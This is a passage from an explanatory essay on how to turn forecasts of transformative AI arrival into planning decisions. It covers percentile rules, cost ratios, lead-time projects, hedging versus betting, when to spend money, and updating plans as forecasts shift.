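and the best readiness date is the one where the two sides are equal:

P(arrival by r) = b ÷ (a + b)

Operations researchers use the same reasoning in the "newsvendor problem", in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing how many customers will come. If being unprepared for a year is nine times as bad as being ready a year early, the right date to be ready by is the 10th percentile of the forecast.

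| Cost of a year unprepared, compared with a year ready early | Percentile to use | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10th | 2027 | 2029 |
| 4 times | 20th | about 2028 | 2031 |
| Equal | 50th | 2030 | 2038 |
| One-ninth | 90th | after 2050 | about 2126 |

The median is the right date only when a year unprepared is exactly as bad as a year ready early, which would be an odd assumption about most emergencies. Kokotajlo's peak year of 2028 would be right if a year unprepared were 2.7 times as bad as a year ready early.

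The table also shows when a disagreement between forecasters matters. Ord and Kokotajlo are eight years apart at the median but only two years apart at the 10th percentile. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a starker example for the arrival of an Automated Coder if companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
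| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Someone preparing for the 10th percentile hardly needs to know which of the three is right, since their dates are five months apart, but at the 90th percentile the dates are 40 years apart and the reader has to choose between them.

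Choosing the wrong percentile also does more harm in one direction than the other. In the invented model, the 10th percentile is late 2028 and the median is 2036.7. Suppose a year unprepared is nine times as bad as a year of being ready early, and the planner prepares for the median anyway. Summed over the eight years between the two dates, the extra expected loss equals about 17 years of early readiness. If a year of either is equally bad and the planner prepares for the 10th percentile, the extra expected loss is only about three years of early readiness. A planner who can't decide between these two ratios should lean towards the early date.

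#### Estimating the costs

The rule depends on how harmful it would be to prepare too late or too early, and people disagree about that as well as about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, considers both errors. If AGI arrives without preparation, there could be dangerous capabilities with no safeguards and hurried, inconsistent regulation. Preparing too early seems less harmful, because a government can use trained experts and the ability to test AI systems whatever happens.

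However, the costs of acting early are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and hard to see. Premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and severely limit defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions it prevented. If *b* is three times what a planner assumed, a cost ratio of nine becomes three, and the right date moves from the 10th percentile to the 25th. That date is still 2028 in Kokotajlo's forecast, but in Ord's it moves from 2029 to about 2032.

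Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for preparations that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and systems for tracking what AI can do. For these preparations, *b* is close to zero, so it is best to be ready as soon as possible and the forecast hardly matters.

A preparation is never worth making if the total probability of arrival is below b ÷ (a + b), because the cumulative curve then never reaches the required level. In the invented model, where 11.5% of the probability has no arrival date, this happens only if a year unprepared costs less than about 13% as much as a year of readiness.

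#### When the loss is permanent

The rule assumes that the damage from being unprepared grows each year and stops once the preparations are ready. A takeover by AI, or an engineered pandemic, might instead do its damage once and permanently. Call that loss C. Delaying readiness by a year then risks C if AI arrives during the year, and saves *b* if AI hasn't yet arrived. Preparations should be ready once

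chance of arrival this year, given none so far > b ÷ C

This rule uses the probability for a single year, whereas the earlier rule used the cumulative probability up to a date. If the loss equals 20 years of readiness costs, the threshold is 5%. In the invented model, the plan should be ready by about the start of 2028, when the chance for the coming year reaches 6%. If the loss equals 100 years of those costs, the threshold is 1%, and the plan should already be ready.

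### Work that takes years to pay off

Some preparations can't be ready by the best date. Work on an institution that takes five years to build would have had to start in 2024 for it to be ready by Ord's 10th percentile. Whether to start it at all then depends on the chance that it will be finished in time.

For a project that takes L years and is worth V if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and nothing otherwise,

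expected value = V × (1 − P(arrival within L years))

Ord gives the example of writing a book, allowing about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and give it time to have an effect. On his forecast there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. After writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, he thought there wasn't time for another one. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

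On Kokotajlo's distribution, slightly more than half of the probability falls within five years, so the book keeps a little less than half of its value. That discount is large, but many projects differ in value by more. A five-year project beats one that pays off immediately if it would do somewhat more than twice as much good, or 1.25 times as much on Ord's forecast. Ord guesses that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years, remains the best about half of the time after allowing for the chance of early arrival.

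A project that finishes at the median date is as likely to be too late as in time. That date is about 12 years away for Ord and about four for Kokotajlo.

Other projects produce benefits year after year. A student who starts training as a safety researcher in 2026 and finishes in 2031 then contributes every year until transformative AI arrives or they retire. The expected number of useful years is the sum, over the years of the career, of the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived. In the invented model, the student has a 75% chance of finishing before it arrives, but can expect only about 7.5 useful years out of a possible 25.

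If compute growth after 2030 is half as fast, the chance of finishing a degree in time rises only from 75% to 77%, but the expected useful years rise from 7.5 to 12.4. A funder deciding how many students to train therefore has to account for growth in the 2030s, though a student who only wants to know whether they will finish in time can mostly ignore it.

The value of work that compounds depends even more on how much probability lies beyond the median, because most of the benefit comes in the work's later years. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. He also recalls that he didn't know what "AI governance" meant when the researcher Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years ago. It is now a field with hundreds of practitioners.

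### Should early arrival count for more than its probability?

The lead-time rule treats a project's value, V, as the same in every scenario where it finishes in time. Many people who work on AI risk think a given effort does more good if AI arrives early. Fewer people are preparing now than will be later, so each of them matters more. The world of 2028 will also look much like today's, which makes it easier to plan for. People who worry about AI risk now have unusually close ties to the leading companies, which could weaken if a government or new companies took over development. Work aimed at early arrival may also remain useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project doesn't help if AI comes in two years.

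Ord accepts much of this. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should put more effort into early scenarios than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he thinks specialists in AI risk are already hedging heavily against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everything they are working on. Others doubt that the specialists lean so far toward early scenarios, since much research on problems other than alignment would take many years to have any effect.

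#### Telling a hedge from a bet

The difference between a hedge and a bet can be put in numbers. Suppose every doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same amount of benefit, and work aimed at one scenario is useless in the others. Call the good done by a given effort, if the scenario comes true, its leverage. The best division of effort is then

share of effort on a scenario = (its probability × its leverage) ÷ (the sum of probability × leverage over all scenarios)

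Ord gives about 10% to arrival by early 2029. If work on that scenario has three times the leverage of other work, it should get 25% of the effort. Kokotajlo gives 28% to about the same period, and with the same leverage that work should get 54%.

A community that put 80% of its effort into arrival by early 2029 would need to believe that this work had about 10 times the leverage of other work on Kokotajlo's distribution, and 36 times on Ord's. The same portfolio could therefore be a strong hedge for one of them and a reckless bet for the other. (If work on early arrival also helps in later scenarios, as its defenders argue, the required leverage is lower.)

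#### Estimates of leverage

The most detailed attempt to estimate leverage is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, so the benefit of safety work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover.

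Two researchers estimated that expected value for each date by multiplying four probabilities. These were the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious failures of reflection or bargaining afterwards.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
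|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. Both researchers thought a sudden arrival in 2027 was more likely to leave a few people in control than one in 2035. They worried more about authoritarian governments for 2045, because China would have had time to catch up.

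On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in 2035 than in 2027, so work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by that much more to do equal good. According to the note, researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once could plausibly achieve this. Funders seem less likely to, because a short timeline leaves little time to spend billions of dollars well. The note tentatively favours timelines of around 2045 for work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, since society is more likely to survive the arrival of advanced AI if it comes then.

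The two researchers don't trust the numbers much. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the highest value on 2027. Their case that people in different positions should plan for different dates doesn't depend on the exact figures.

#### Spending now or later

Funders also have to decide when to spend. Money that a funder invests for a year grows, but it may be worthless if AI arrives in the meantime. If g is the yearly growth in resources and h is the chance of arrival during the year, waiting is better when

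(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI safety, has historically grown 10–25% a year. Ord's forecast of a 20% chance of arrival over five years works out to 4.4% a year, so waiting is better if resources grow more than 4.6% a year. Kokotajlo's distribution implies about 11% a year until January 2029 and 15% a year over the next presidential term, which raises the required growth to about 12% and then 18%. On Ord's forecast, a funder should wait even if growth is at the low end of the historical range, but on Kokotajlo's, only if it is at the upper end.

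This leaves out crowding. If governments and other funders take up the best opportunities, so that a given sum does 10% less good each year, the required growth on Ord's forecast rises from 4.6% to 16%. The current lack of competition is then a stronger reason to spend now than the chance that AI arrives early.

#### A different world in 2035

Ord's other argument is that the world can change a lot before transformative AI arrives. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans that rely on the current president or leading companies lose value with every year of delay, and ideas that look politically impossible today may become practical. He also advises against claims that would look foolish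 if transformative AI came late, since people who care about the risk would still need to be believed in 2035.

### When the forecast itself moves

Kokotajlo's distribution has changed a lot since Ord used it. In March, the 10th percentile for AI at least as good as top experts was in 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, a project that finishes at the end of 2027 loses between a third and two-thirds of its value, and a plan meant to be ready by the 10th percentile would have to be ready almost immediately.

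Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, but notes that there are many sceptics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), an October review of the previous 18 months, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and mostly only company leaders had been too optimistic. Events that those leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

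Todd's review is a reason to put more probability on early dates, because it tests the growth rates that matter for the next few years. It is much weaker evidence about the late tail, since 18 months of fast progress can't show where progress would level off.

A plan therefore needs a way to change when the forecast does. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans that assume late arrival if AI systems can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. They also warn against making any response automatic. AI has already crossed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years ago, such as passing professional examinations, and policy changed little each time.

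They would also tie different policies to different events. Security measures should follow the first demonstration of a dangerous capability, which may come well before transformative AI. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to start earlier on the laws and budgets behind it, which take years to prepare.

The table matches common decisions with the part of the distribution each one depends on. The last column lists the inputs most likely to change the answer.

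| Decision | Number to use | Inputs to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans that are cheap to keep ready | The 10th percentile or earlier, from b ÷ (a + b) | Current effective compute, the low end of the requirement distribution, how much AI speeds up research |
| Protection against a permanent loss | The chance of arrival in the coming year | The same, along with demonstrations of dangerous capabilities |
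| A book or other project that takes up to about five years | The chance of arrival before it finishes | Algorithmic progress, chips that companies have already ordered |
| Training researchers | The expected number of useful years before arrival | Growth in the 2030s, the median requirement, the date of any slowdown |
| Building institutions or a new field | The chance of arrival after the institution is working, including the late tail | Orders for chipmaking equipment, growth in the 2030s, limits on spending and algorithms |
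| Spending money now or investing it | The yearly chance of arrival, compared with growth in resources | Near-term inputs, how quickly other funders enter the field |
| Help for displaced workers | The chance of arrival before new laws take effect | Jobs, wages and productivity, as well as the near-term inputs |
| Preparations that cost more to maintain than to lack | The 90th percentile, or no date at all | Ceilings on compute, evidence that current methods lack something essential |
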